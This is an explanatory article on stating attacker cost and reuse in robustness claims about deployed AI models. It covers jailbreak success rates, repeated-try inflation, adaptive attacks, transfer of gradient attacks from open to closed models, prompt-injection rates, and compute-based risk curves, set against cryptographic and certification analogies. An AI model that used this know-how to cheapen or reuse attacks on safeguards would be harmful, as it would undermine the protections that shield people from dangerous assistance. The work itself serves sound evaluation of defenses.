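# Stating attacker cost and attack reuse in robustness claims about deployed AI models

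## What a robustness claim says and what a success rate leaves out

A robustness claim is a statement that an AI model, together with its safeguards, resists a stated kind of attack. The attacks are attempts to get harmful help from the model, such as help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers make these claims when they release a model, and governments, outside testers and customers rely on them to judge whether the release is acceptable. Evaluators usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on which an attack works within a stated number of tries. A model with a 3% rate may be no safer than one with a 30% rate, because the rate leaves out the resources the attacker used and how often the attacker or anyone else can reuse a successful attack.

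### How developers protect a deployed model

Developers protect a model with several layers of safeguards. They train the model to decline dangerous requests (refusal training). They add filters, also called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and stop the exchange if either looks dangerous. Afterwards they search stored conversations for patterns of misuse (monitoring), and they use account rules to limit who may use which model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes most of these layers for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking skills that the company released in June 2026, and states that no layer is a perfect defense alone. If Fable 5's filters flag a request, it goes to a less capable model. At launch the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

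Anthropic offers the same underlying model to vetted organizations under a second name, Mythos, with looser safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that this arrangement continues for the current versions. A robustness claim that holds for Fable may therefore not hold for Mythos, even though the two have the same weights. Resistance to an attack depends on both the model and its safeguards, so a robustness claim has to specify both.

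A jailbreak is an input technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks differ in reach. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behavior. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". In June 2026, a US government order prompted by a jailbreak led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. The company considered that jailbreak minor.

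Some robustness claims contain no rate. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and that it aimed to make such jailbreaks "very expensive to produce". For the successor model, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". Making jailbreaks expensive is a sensible aim, given that Anthropic suspects no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance. But a reader cannot tell whether "very expensive" means $500 or $5 million.

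### How the success rate depends on the number of tries

To compute a success rate, an evaluator draws up a list of harmful requests, applies the attack to each, sends the results to the model, and asks a judge (a person or another AI system) to mark each answer as a success or a failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, points out that the term is misleading because the rate is the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that worked. Suppose an evaluator makes 50 tries on each of 100 requests, and 60 of the requests yield one harmful answer each. Evaluators usually report this as 60%, although only 60 of the 5,000 tries succeeded.

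If every try on a request has the same chance p of working, and the tries are independent, then the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1%, this comes to about 10% for ten tries, 40% for 50 tries and 98% for 392 tries.

The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize. Huang and colleagues had reported that their new attack succeeded on 89% of requests against a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, while an established attack succeeded on 31%. They collected 392 answers to each request for the new attack and passed the most promising one to the judge, but collected only one answer for the established attack. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and nobody can conclude from them which attack is better.

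How much of an impressive rate comes from persistence alone? Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study and put them to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak whatever and with the model set to give varied answers. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The earlier study had reported 31% for a single plain try on that model, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods at around 50 tries. The judges differed, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, but it is hard to see much sophistication in the gap between them. (The requests were also a weak test of harm. Of ten in the category of political activities, only one clearly broke the policy it was supposed to break.)

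The formula applies to one request at a time, and very different sets of requests can have the same average success rate. If 20 requests in 100 always work and the other 80 never do, the average single-try rate is 20%, and it is still 20% after 49 tries. If all 100 requests have a 20% chance on each try, the single-try rate is the same, but the rate after 49 tries is practically 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder form of this in their experiments. Under most settings of the model, the single-try rate stayed near 20%, while the rate over 49 tries climbed as small chances of success spread to more requests.

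VentureBeat reported similar figures for a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, from its system card (the technical report published with a model). They concern prompt injection, a related attack in which someone plants instructions in material that the model processes for its user. In one setting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had carried an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts without safeguards would have been enough to reach 79%. Presumably some targets were breached early and others were not breached in any of the 200 attempts, so an evaluator who wants the 200-attempt rate has to measure it rather than calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

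### Errors in the rate and effort behind it

Fixing the number of tries makes two rates comparable in principle, but Chouldechova and colleagues set a second condition, that the rates be accurate. Judges make different mistakes on different models. In one worked example, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each. Most of its errors are false alarms on one model and misses on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

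Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that many tries make false alarms worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it will report a "success" on about 40% of requests after 50 tries each, even if the model never gave any harmful help. Small test sets add sampling error. With 75 successes on 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

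None of these corrections accounts for the attacker's effort. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the network) per request for one standard attack at its default settings, and about 60,000 plus the judging for another. The first can also reach substantial success rates with far fewer steps than its default, so the effort required varies even for a single attack. Most papers report only the point at which their attack did best.

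A low attack success rate may only mean that the attacker did not try hard. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. By adapting their attacks to each defense and using a lot of computing power, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. This is strong evidence that the original evaluations used weak attackers, but it does not show how much a successful attack costs. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power and say they did not aim to measure how hard each defense was to break. A reader who sees a 2% success rate in one paper and 95% in another therefore cannot tell whether the increase took $50 or $50,000 to achieve.

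### The cost of one use

An attacker's spending falls into two parts. The finding cost is what it takes to discover a working attack and confirm it, and the attacker pays it once. The per-use cost is what each further use of the known attack costs. If a "use" means one harmful request that the model answers, then

cost per use = finding cost / number of uses + per-use cost

Suppose an attack costs $5,000 to find and $1 to use. An attacker with a single request pays $5,001 for one answer. Over 10,000 uses, the cost of finding the attack comes to 50 cents per use, so each answer costs $1.50. Spreading the cost of finding an attack over all its uses is called amortization. The safeguards are equally strong in both cases, but each answer is more than 3,000 times cheaper in the second.

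The per-try success rate of a known attack affects its per-use cost, because someone has to pay for the failed tries. If one try costs 20 cents and one in five works, a success costs $1 on average. If the developer improves the filters so that only one try in ten works, the per-use cost doubles to $2. For an attack that cost $5,000 to find and is used 10,000 times, the better filters raise the total cost per use from $1.50 to $2.50, while doubling the finding cost to $10,000 would raise it only to $2. For an attacker with one request, the better filters add $1 to a bill of $5,001, while doubling the finding cost adds $5,000. Which improvement matters more therefore depends on how many times the attack will be used. That number depends on the attackers and how widely the attack circulates, so it can't be determined by testing the model alone.

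The result is an average over everyone who uses the attack, so any one person may pay a different amount. Someone who copies the technique from a friend pays $1 per request from the first request on, because someone else has already paid the $5,000.

### Four kinds of reuse

The number of uses can grow in four directions, and evidence about one of them is not evidence about the others.

An attack developed on one request may work on others. Evaluators sometimes search for a separate attack on each request and sometimes apply one attack to all of them, and both results are called attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found both kinds of rate labeled "Top-1" in well-known papers. The difference is large in the cost equation, because a separate search incurs the finding cost for every request, while a universal jailbreak incurs it once. It also matters whether evaluators scored the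 attack on new requests or on the ones they used to develop it. Only new requests measure transfer, which is the success of an attack on a request or model other than the one it was developed on.

An attack found on one model may work on others. An attacker can then search for an attack on a model that is cheap to query, or on one that runs on their own computer where no developer is watching, and use only the finished attack on the protected model. In that case, the cost of finding the attack depends on the safeguards of a product that the developer making the claim does not control.

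Once someone has found an attack, other people may use it. Two of the four scores in Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks address this. One measures how easily someone can obtain the technique, and the other measures how much effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack. A technique that is already public gets the full score for ease of access, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero. If the confidential technique is published, that score can rise from zero to full in an afternoon with no change in the model.

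An attack may keep working until the developer blocks it. The time from discovery to blocking is the attack's shelf life. After the June 2026 report on Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, whoever uses it. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

The first three factors multiply. If 100 people have an attack that works on 50 requests and two models, and each person tries every combination once, the attack is used 50 × 2 × 100 = 10,000 times, which is the $1.50 case above. A short shelf life reduces that total. If the developer blocks the attack after a tenth of those uses, the cost of finding it is $5 per use and the total cost is $6 per use.

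### When the lower success rate is the cheaper model to misuse

A hypothetical comparison of two models shows how much a success rate can mislead. Evaluators test both models with the same 100 harmful requests and spend $6 per request, or $600 per model, searching for an attack that works on that request alone. The search succeeds for 30 requests on Model A and three on Model B. The reported success rates are therefore 30% and 3%, which makes Model B look ten times as robust.

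It is for an attacker who works in the same way. Finding each success costs $600 / 30 = $20 on Model A and $200 on Model B. Each success serves only one request, and using it costs another $1, so an answer costs $21 from Model A and $201 from Model B, however many answers the attacker wants.

Suppose a longer, $5,000 search on Model B finds a universal jailbreak that costs $1 per use, and a search of the same size on Model A finds nothing reusable.

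| Number of uses | Model A, separate searches | Model B, separate searches | Model B, universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21 | $201 | $5,001 |
| 250 | $21 | $201 | $21 |
| 10,000 | $21 | $201 | $1.50 |

Model A is cheaper to misuse for up to 250 uses, and Model B is cheaper beyond that. At 10,000 uses, the whole campaign costs $15,000 on Model B and $210,000 on Model A. Attacks on Model A also fail on 70% of requests at this budget, while the universal jailbreak works on most requests to Model B. The evaluators measured the 3% correctly, but their $600 budget was too small to find an attack that costs $5,000 to find.

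## How cryptography and product certification state the cost of an attack

Cryptographers have long stated a system's security as the amount of work the most efficient known attack takes, which they call the work factor. They do this because an attacker with unlimited time can break any ordinary cipher by trying every possible key. They usually give the work factor in "bits of security". NIST, the US standards agency, defines a system as having S bits of security if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations, so each extra bit doubles the work.

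AES-128, a widely used cipher, has 2^128 possible keys. An attacker who has one message in both plain and encrypted form can encrypt the plain version under one key after another until the result matches, which takes 2^127 tries on average. According to *Break a dozen secret keys, get a million more for free* (Bernstein, 2015), graphics chips at that time performed about 2^58 multiplications a year for each watt of power, so all the power that humanity uses would be enough for about 2^102 a year. Even if testing a key took only one multiplication, the search would last some 33 million years. But Bernstein estimates that serious attackers can carry out more than 2^80 operations in a year, so they could break a system with 80 bits of security.

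A stated cost also needs a probability of success, because an attacker may get lucky early. Someone who tries a tenth of the keys has a one-in-ten chance of finding the right one. Bernstein points out that if a designer defines the cost of breaking a system as the median cost, an attacker with fewer resources may still have a 40% chance of success. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013) gives an example of a fuller claim. The claim is that an attacker limited to 2^100 bit operations and 2^50 message blocks cannot break AES-CBC-MAC, a method for detecting forged messages, with a probability above 2^-20, or about one in a million. A reader can compare those limits with a particular attacker's resources. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a risk-compute curve, which plots attack success against the computation used.

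### Attacks on many targets at once

The figure of 2^127 assumes that the attacker wants one particular key. Suppose instead that 2^40 users (about a trillion) have each encrypted the same known message under their own AES-128 key, and the attacker would be content with any of the keys. The attacker sorts the encrypted messages into a list, encrypts the known message under a guessed key, and looks the result up in the list. Each guess now has 2^40 chances in 2^128 of matching something, so the attacker can expect the first key after about

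2^128 / 2^40 = 2^88 guesses

Finding any one of T keys generally takes about 1/T of the work of finding a particular one. An attacker targeting 2^40 different 128-bit keys can expect to find about a thousand of them with 2^98 guesses. Searching all 2^128 possibilities finds every key and takes little more work than finding a particular one.

How much an attacker gains from having many targets depends on the system. Bernstein compares a cipher with 80-bit keys to a system based on 160-bit elliptic curves. Breaking one particular key takes around 2^80 operations in either system. The table shows the average number of keys an attacker finds when about a million (2^20) people use each system.

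| Operations spent | Keys found, 80-bit cipher | Keys found, 160-bit elliptic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2^60 | 1 | about a trillionth |
| 2^70 | about 1,000 | about a millionth |
| 2^80 | all | 1 |
| 2^90 | all | all |

An attacker who can perform 2^70 operations recovers a thousand of the cipher's keys and almost certainly none of the elliptic-curve keys. On elliptic curves, the attacker saves work only after breaking the first key. Breaking all million keys takes 2^90 operations, an average of 2^70 each. So two systems can have the same number of bits of security and give their users as a group very different protection.

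Specialists still overlook how having many messages to attack can make it easier to break one. The designers of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, wrote that their settings met the target security levels "with a large margin". *Multi-ciphertext security degradation for lattices* (Bernstein, 2022) describes an attack on one of those settings that breaks one of 2^40 encrypted messages with 2^88 guesses.

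### Paying once for many breaks

An attacker can also do most of the work before choosing a target. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, considered a cipher with N possible keys. Trying every key takes N operations for each target. Storing the result for every key makes each later break almost instant, but takes N words of memory. In Hellman's compromise, the attacker performs N operations once, and afterwards needs about N^(2/3) operations per key and N^(2/3) words of memory.

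The attacker starts from a random key, encrypts a fixed message under it, trims the result to the length of a key, and uses that as the next key. Repeating this produces a long chain of keys, and the attacker stores only the first and last. To break a user's key, the attacker obtains the fixed message encrypted under it, trims the result, and continues the chain from there until it reaches a stored endpoint. The attacker then rebuilds that chain from its first key, and the key just before the user's trimmed result is normally the right one. If there were a million possible keys, the attacker would build about 100 tables of 100 chains with 100 steps each. This would take a million operations in advance and then about 10,000 to break each key.

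Hellman applied this to DES, the US encryption standard of the time, which had 56-bit keys. A machine costing about $4 million would spend roughly a year on the preparation and then find 100 keys a day. Hellman put the cost at about $10 per key, give or take a factor of ten, compared with $5,000 for trying every key. The low price assumes that the machine runs at full capacity for five years and finds more than 180,000 keys. An attacker who wanted only 100 keys would pay about $40,000 for each. The saving also depends on how people use the cipher. If the system chains blocks of text and the attacker knows the message but cannot choose it, the tables are useless, but trying every key still works. A defender can therefore sometimes make an attack less reusable without making it harder to find a single key.

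Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret over an open line using a large prime number, which need not be secret. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) presented Logjam, an attack on internet connections that use this exchange. The slowest steps of the best attack depend only on the prime, so an attacker can do them in advance and reuse the results for every connection with that prime. Many servers still accepted 512-bit primes, a leftover from US export rules of the 1990s, and 82% of the vulnerable ones used the same prime. The precomputation took seven days for each prime, after which breaking a connection took a median of 70 seconds.

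The precomputation took about 89,000 core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour), and each connection then took about ten core-minutes. By the formula for cost per use, an attacker with one target spends the full 89,000 core-hours on it. Spread over a million connections, the precomputation adds only about five core-minutes to each, for a total of about 15 core-minutes per connection. Adrian and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack, FREAK, in which the attacker has to spend several hours on a new calculation whenever a server generates a new key.

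For 1024-bit primes, then in common use, Adrian and colleagues estimated that an attack would take 45 million core-years of precomputation and 30 core-days per connection. Hardly anyone would do that much computation to attack one connection, but a single precomputation would have allowed eavesdropping on 18% of popular secure websites, and a second would have exposed 66% of the servers for one common type of private network. They concluded that a state could plausibly carry out the attack.

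Bernstein recommends a larger shared elliptic curve over a separate curve for each server. If the first break is infeasible, it doesn't matter how little work the later ones would take. This applies only where the defender can make the first break infeasible, as cipher designers can by choosing longer keys.

### How certifiers score effort

The makers of bank cards and other secure chips cannot count operations in the same way, because an attack may involve microscopes, lasers and weeks of skilled work. Evaluators certify such products under the Common Criteria, an international standard, and score the "attack potential" that an attacker needs. The general method has five factors:

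- elapsed time
- expertise
- knowledge of the product
- window of opportunity, meaning the access to the product that the attack requires
- equipment

Each factor earns points, and a higher total means a harder attack.

Evaluators use a modified version of the general Common Criteria method for smartcards. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, replaces the window of opportunity with the number of cards the attacker needs. It also gives separate points for identification, which is the effort of creating the attack and demonstrating that it works, and exploitation, which is the effort of repeating it on another card. Evaluators assume that a different attacker repeats the attack, following a script with full instructions from the first attacker. The two scores correspond to the finding cost and the per-use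 cost of a jailbreak. The general method does not separate them, but organizations that rely on smartcard certificates need to know how much effort an attack takes once someone publishes a script.

Thiebeauld (2015) scored an attack that uses statistical analysis to extract an AES key from a secure element, a chip that stores secrets. The points per factor are the same in ENISA's 2025 draft.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
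|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Number of cards | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The sum is 26. In the 2025 draft, a total of 25 to 30 means the product resists attackers with "Moderate" potential, and "High" starts at 31. Six of the 26 points come from design information that the manufacturer shares only with teams that strictly need it. If that information leaked, the total would fall to 20, which is rated "Basic".

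Exploitation is easier because the script lets a proficient attacker do in a day, with public instructions, what took an expert a month and secret design documents. If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, later attackers have nothing left to do, and ENISA awards no points for exploitation. In Thiebeauld's example that would leave 17 points, which is again "Basic". A universal jailbreak that anyone can copy and paste is similar, although each use still takes some effort.

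ENISA also considers how long the result of an attack stays useful. If extracting a card's key takes a week, but the bank deactivates the key within days of learning that the card is missing, the attack is "not practical". If the card contains a key for the whole system, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. The same consideration applies to how long a jailbreak stays useful. A score can also fall over time. After a date that the certification body sets, the effort of inventing a new type of attack no longer earns points, so a later evaluation of a similar card may give a lower total even if the card is no weaker.

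Evaluators are unlikely to attack a product for more than three months, so they estimate the effort of longer attacks. ENISA allows extra points for attacks that would take more than four months, but only if the extrapolation rests on measurements or analysis rather than intuition or a lucky success. Evaluators may also work on special samples with some protections switched off. They then score the attack twice. The first score covers the attack as they performed it, plus points for the difficulty of obtaining such samples. The second covers the attack as an outsider without samples would have to perform it. The lower total usually counts. An AI developer who gives testers special access could report the same two scores.

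The scheme's weak point is that it adds the identification and exploitation scores into one total. An attack with 17 points for identification and 9 for exploitation gets the same total as one with 9 for identification and 17 for exploitation, although the first is much better suited to mass use. The total does not account for the expected number of uses, so a reader who cares about reuse needs both subtotals.

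### Break once, run everywhere

Companies that protect films and music against copying call the worst case "break once, run everywhere". In 2002, Peter Biddle defended Palladium, Microsoft's plan for secure hardware in personal computers, against the charge that it had this weakness. He argued that each machine would have its own key, so hacking one would not reveal another's secrets. Nomen Nescio (2002), an anonymous member of a cryptography mailing list, objected that someone who broke one machine could still extract its protected content. Wagner (2002) replied on the same list that the answer depends on the application, so nobody can judge Palladium in isolation.

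The difference is what the attacker obtains. A key specific to one machine is useless on others, but a film copied from that machine plays on all of them. A jailbreak is more like the film, because it is often text or a procedure that other people can repeat from their own accounts. Separate accounts do not prevent this reuse, just as separate machine keys do not prevent a copied film from playing elsewhere.

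The problem persists. In *Narrowbeer*, Roudot and Sabt (2025) attacked Widevine, a system that protects streamed video, and replayed the same license on different desktop devices. Rambus' *Self-Protecting Digital Content*, a white paper from about 2003, assumes that attackers will break some players of any major standard, so it recommends systems that can survive a break and adapt to new threats. For a language model, that would mean judging safeguards partly by how quickly the developer can block a jailbreak once someone has found it.

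### The market price of a vulnerability

Ordinary software has no key length from which to calculate the cost of an attack. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed using a market to find this cost. Schechter defines the "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in the system.

Rewards can bound the cost to break a product from both sides. If a company offers $100 for a working attack on a product and someone sells it one, a criminal could have bought the same attack for $100, so the cost to break is at most $100. For a lower bound, the company offers a reward for every new vulnerability in its own product and repairs each one reported. When the reports stop, it can claim that the cost to break is at least the reward.

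Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, illustrates this with a fictional company whose reward for reporting a vulnerability starts at $250 and rises steadily until someone claims it. After 32 days without a report, the reward has reached $1,018. The company buys a vulnerability in a competitor's product for $100 and can then argue that its own product is more secure. The comparison holds only until the competitor fixes the flaw.

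Schechter also notes the problem of reuse in a footnote. A system that costs $1,000 to break may be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, but only if the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Under Ozment's rule, which accounts for reuse, the unclaimed reward should be at least as large as the total value of the information the product protects across all customers and installations. Ozment concedes that for widely used software this total will almost certainly exceed any reward, although attackers may struggle to turn access into money. Ozment considers the reward more useful for comparing products than as an absolute guarantee.

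An unclaimed reward is also limited evidence of security. People who can earn more by using or selling a vulnerability have no financial reason to report it. If few capable people took part, the reward may have gone unclaimed because of a lack of interest rather than strong security.

### How far the analogy holds for language models

Cryptographers can state a figure as precise as "128 bits" because they have tried for decades to find better attacks than the known ones and failed. According to Bernstein, the best public attacks on well-chosen elliptic curves in 2015 were not much better than those of thirty years earlier. Even so, Bernstein allows that a much better attack may exist and that someone may already be using it in secret.

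Cost estimates for other systems have been less reliable. The security of RSA, another widely used system, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and researchers keep finding faster ways to factor them. In 2000, Silverman predicted that a public effort would break a 768-bit RSA key in 2019 and estimated the work at 2^71.7 instructions. A public team announced the break in 2009, using about 2^66.5 processor cycles. If an instruction counts as one cycle, Silverman's estimate was too high by a factor of almost 40. Before 2003, predictions for a machine that could break a 1024-bit key in a year put its cost in the trillions of dollars. That year, Shamir and Tromer published a design that would cost about $10 million. Two years later, other researchers questioned whether that design was feasible and proposed one that would cost twenty times as much.

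Language models resemble RSA more than AES, and the cost of attacking them is probably even more uncertain. A cipher's number of possible keys gives a starting figure that better attacks then reduce, but a language model has no such figure. Researchers also have far less time to study any one model. Anthropic, for example, released both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.2, in 2026.

An evaluator therefore measures the cost of the best attack tried so far. If testers find a universal jailbreak for $5,000, then luck aside, the cheapest attack costs at most $5,000. Spending $5,000 without finding one shows only that their own methods failed at that price, and another team with a better method may need only $500. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defenses they tested by using better-adapted attacks.

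The rule that having T targets divides the attacker's work by T doesn't apply to AI models either. It holds for ciphers because users choose their keys at random, so each guess is equally likely to match any of them. A model resists some harmful requests more strongly than others, so an attack attempt is not equally likely to succeed on each.

The developer of a deployed model has some advantages over the designer of a cipher. An attacker can test cipher keys on a private computer without anyone noticing, but has to send at least the final attack on a deployed model to the developer's servers, where filters and monitoring may catch it. The developer can also raise the cost of an attack later by adding a filter, whereas the cost of breaking a fixed cipher only falls as attacks and computers improve. A cost figure for a language model therefore needs a date and a description of the safeguards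 running at the time.

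## Choosing a unit of attacker effort and plotting success against it

Attacking a deployed model takes queries to the model, computing power, money, skilled people's time, and accounts that the developer may close. An evaluator can report any of these as the measure of an attacker's effort. They are hard to convert into one another, and attackers differ in which one they run out of first.

| Unit | Who can count it | Which attacker it limits |
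|---|---|---|
| Target queries | Attacker, tester and developer | One whose access the developer rations or watches |
| Computing operations | Anyone, if the model's weights are public; otherwise only the developer | One who runs models on their own hardware |
| Dollars | Whoever pays the bill | One with little money |
| Expert hours | Only the people who did the work | One with few skilled helpers |
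| Flagged queries and lost accounts | The developer; an attacker sees only blocks and bans | One who cannot easily replace an account |

Expert hours are the easiest kind of attacker effort to lose track of. An attack that consists of eight ready-made templates seems to take almost no effort when an evaluator runs it, because the evaluator makes only eight queries and nobody recorded how long the inventors took to write the templates.

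Dollars are the natural unit for comparing an attack's cost with the attacker's gain, but that cost changes with the model's price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). An attempt with 200 input tokens and 300 output tokens therefore costs about 1.4 cents. If the model writes 3,000 tokens, most of them reasoning, the attempt costs about 12 cents. Anthropic also sells a faster mode at twice the price, so the same attack could cost twice as much without the model being any harder to break.

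### Computing operations as a common scale

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose measuring attacker effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. They want a counterpart to cryptography's work factor, and they object to query counts because one step of an elaborate attack can take many times more computing than one step of a simple attack. Unlike running time, the number of operations doesn't depend on the chip or on how well the software is tuned. It also puts the target model, the attacker's own models and the judge on one scale. Anyone who knows the hardware and its rental price can convert the total into energy, GPU-hours or dollars.

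The accounting starts from a standard approximation. Running a model once over a text takes about 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and L is the number of tokens. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply it to three attacks:

- A template attack (JailBroken) picks a ready-made disguise at random for each try. One step costs 2 × N × L for the target's answer plus 2 × N × L for the judge that checks it, each with its own N and L.
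- A rewriting attack (PAIR) has a second language model revise the request after each failure, which adds 2 × N × L for that model.
- A gradient attack (GCG) uses the target's weights to search for a string of text that makes the model comply. Each step adds the equivalent of 131 runs of the target over the prompt: 128 to test candidate strings and three to calculate which changes look promising.

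The empirical risk at a budget of k steps is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within k steps. For the same budget, the evaluator averages the operations spent per request, counting only those up to the first success. Plotting risk against average operations across budgets gives the risk-compute curve.

Suppose an attacker tries four requests, and each step of the attack takes 10 TFLOPs (10 trillion operations). The attack succeeds at step 1 on the first request, at step 2 on the second, at step 4 on the third, and never on the fourth.

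| Steps allowed | Risk | Average TFLOPs per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 17.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 22.5 |
| 4 | 75% | 27.5 |

Ehghaghi and colleagues summarize such a curve with two numbers. One is compute to 50% risk, the average compute used per request at the smallest budget that reaches 50% success, here 17.5 TFLOPs. Half of those requests fail, so the attacker uses 17.5 / 0.5 = 35 TFLOPs per success.

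The other number, average efficiency, is defined as the area under the curve divided by the total computation. That is the curve's average height, about 0.35 in the example if the curve starts from zero. However, the paper's tables give it in thousandths of risk per TFLOP, which would require dividing by the total again. The printed values fit that reading. On one model, the gradient attack broke practically every request, and compute to 50% risk was 59.3 TFLOPs. A straight line from zero to full success at 59.3 TFLOPs has an average height of 0.5, and 0.5 / 59.3 is 8.4 thousandths, which matches the table. This figure drops whenever the evaluator lets a stalled attack run longer, so it can only compare tests that stopped after the same number of steps.

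### What ten models showed

The study covered ten models with public weights, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the attacks on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. They allowed at most ten steps per request and repeated each test with ten random seeds. They used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to judge the answers.

Four of the models are successive training stages of Tulu 3. Its developers started from a base model, trained it on example answers (SFT), then on preferences between answers (DPO), and finally with rewards for tasks whose answers a program can check (RLVR). The table gives the average TFLOPs needed to reach 50% risk on HarmBench.

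| Tulu 3 stage | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack | Template attack's success rate after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 100% |
| SFT | not reached | not reached | 52.4 | 50% |
| DPO | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 | 67% |
| RLVR | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 90% |

The model resisted attacks best after the SFT stage, and later training reduced the effort needed to attack it. Developers normally release the last stage, so measuring attacker effort on an earlier one may overstate the released model's robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the later training data contained few attacks and rewarded things other than careful refusal, but they did not test this.

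Where an attack never reached 50% success, they report its cost as infinite, but ten steps are too few to establish that. The gradient attack still succeeded on 31% of requests to the SFT model, and a longer search might well have passed 50%. It would be more accurate to report a censored estimate, meaning that the cost is greater than the effort used in the test. The SFT model's cost of 52.4 under the template attack is also fragile, because the success rate ended at 50%, give or take two points. Chance alone could have left it just below 50%, and the cost would then have been reported as infinite.

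Safety training also had mixed effects. For Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model, extra safety training raised the compute needed to reach 50% risk from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs under the rewriting attack and from 21.2 to 24.5 under the template attack. The gradient attack reached 50% risk only on the safety-trained version, at 189 TFLOPs. Anyone who tested only one of these attacks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

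An average over all requests can also hide a category that takes less compute to attack. Under the template attack, the compute needed to reach 50% risk for the safety-trained model varied about fivefold between kinds of harm on HarmBench, with harassment at the high end and cybercrime at the low end. On JailbreakBench the spread was about threefold. A claim about hacking help should therefore state the compute needed for hacking requests, because harassment requests raise the overall average and would make the model look more robust to hacking requests than it is.

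Ehghaghi and colleagues also developed gradient attacks on a small open model and sent them unchanged to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The success rate soon levelled off at 15% on HarmBench and 6% on JailbreakBench, however long the search continued. The paper identifies the small model inconsistently, as the DPO stage of Tulu 3 in the setup description but as Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results, table captions and figures. It was almost certainly Qwen2.5-0.5B. At the reported efficiency of 4.9 thousandths of risk per TFLOP, and with risk at most 15%, the attack cannot have used more than about 31 TFLOPs of compute per request. To reach 50%, the gradient attack needed 521 TFLOPs on Tulu 3 DPO but only 20 on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

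### Checking a row by hand

The template attack's 25.7 TFLOPs on Tulu 3 RLVR is the easiest entry to recalculate. The target and the judge each have about 8 billion parameters. Ehghaghi and colleagues put the typical answer at 180 to 320 tokens and the judge's input at 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. One step should then cost

target: 2 × 8 billion × 180 to 320 = 2.9 to 5.1 TFLOPs

judge: 2 × 8 billion × 1,800 to 2,200 = 28.8 to 35.2 TFLOPs

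or 32 to 40 TFLOPs in total. The table has the attack reaching 50% risk for less than the price of a single step, so the entry does not match the formula. The gradient attack's 503.6 in the same row is at least possible, since one step comes to between 199 and 292 TFLOPs. The rewriting attack's 72.4 cannot be checked, because the paper gives no typical length for the text that the rewriting model processes.

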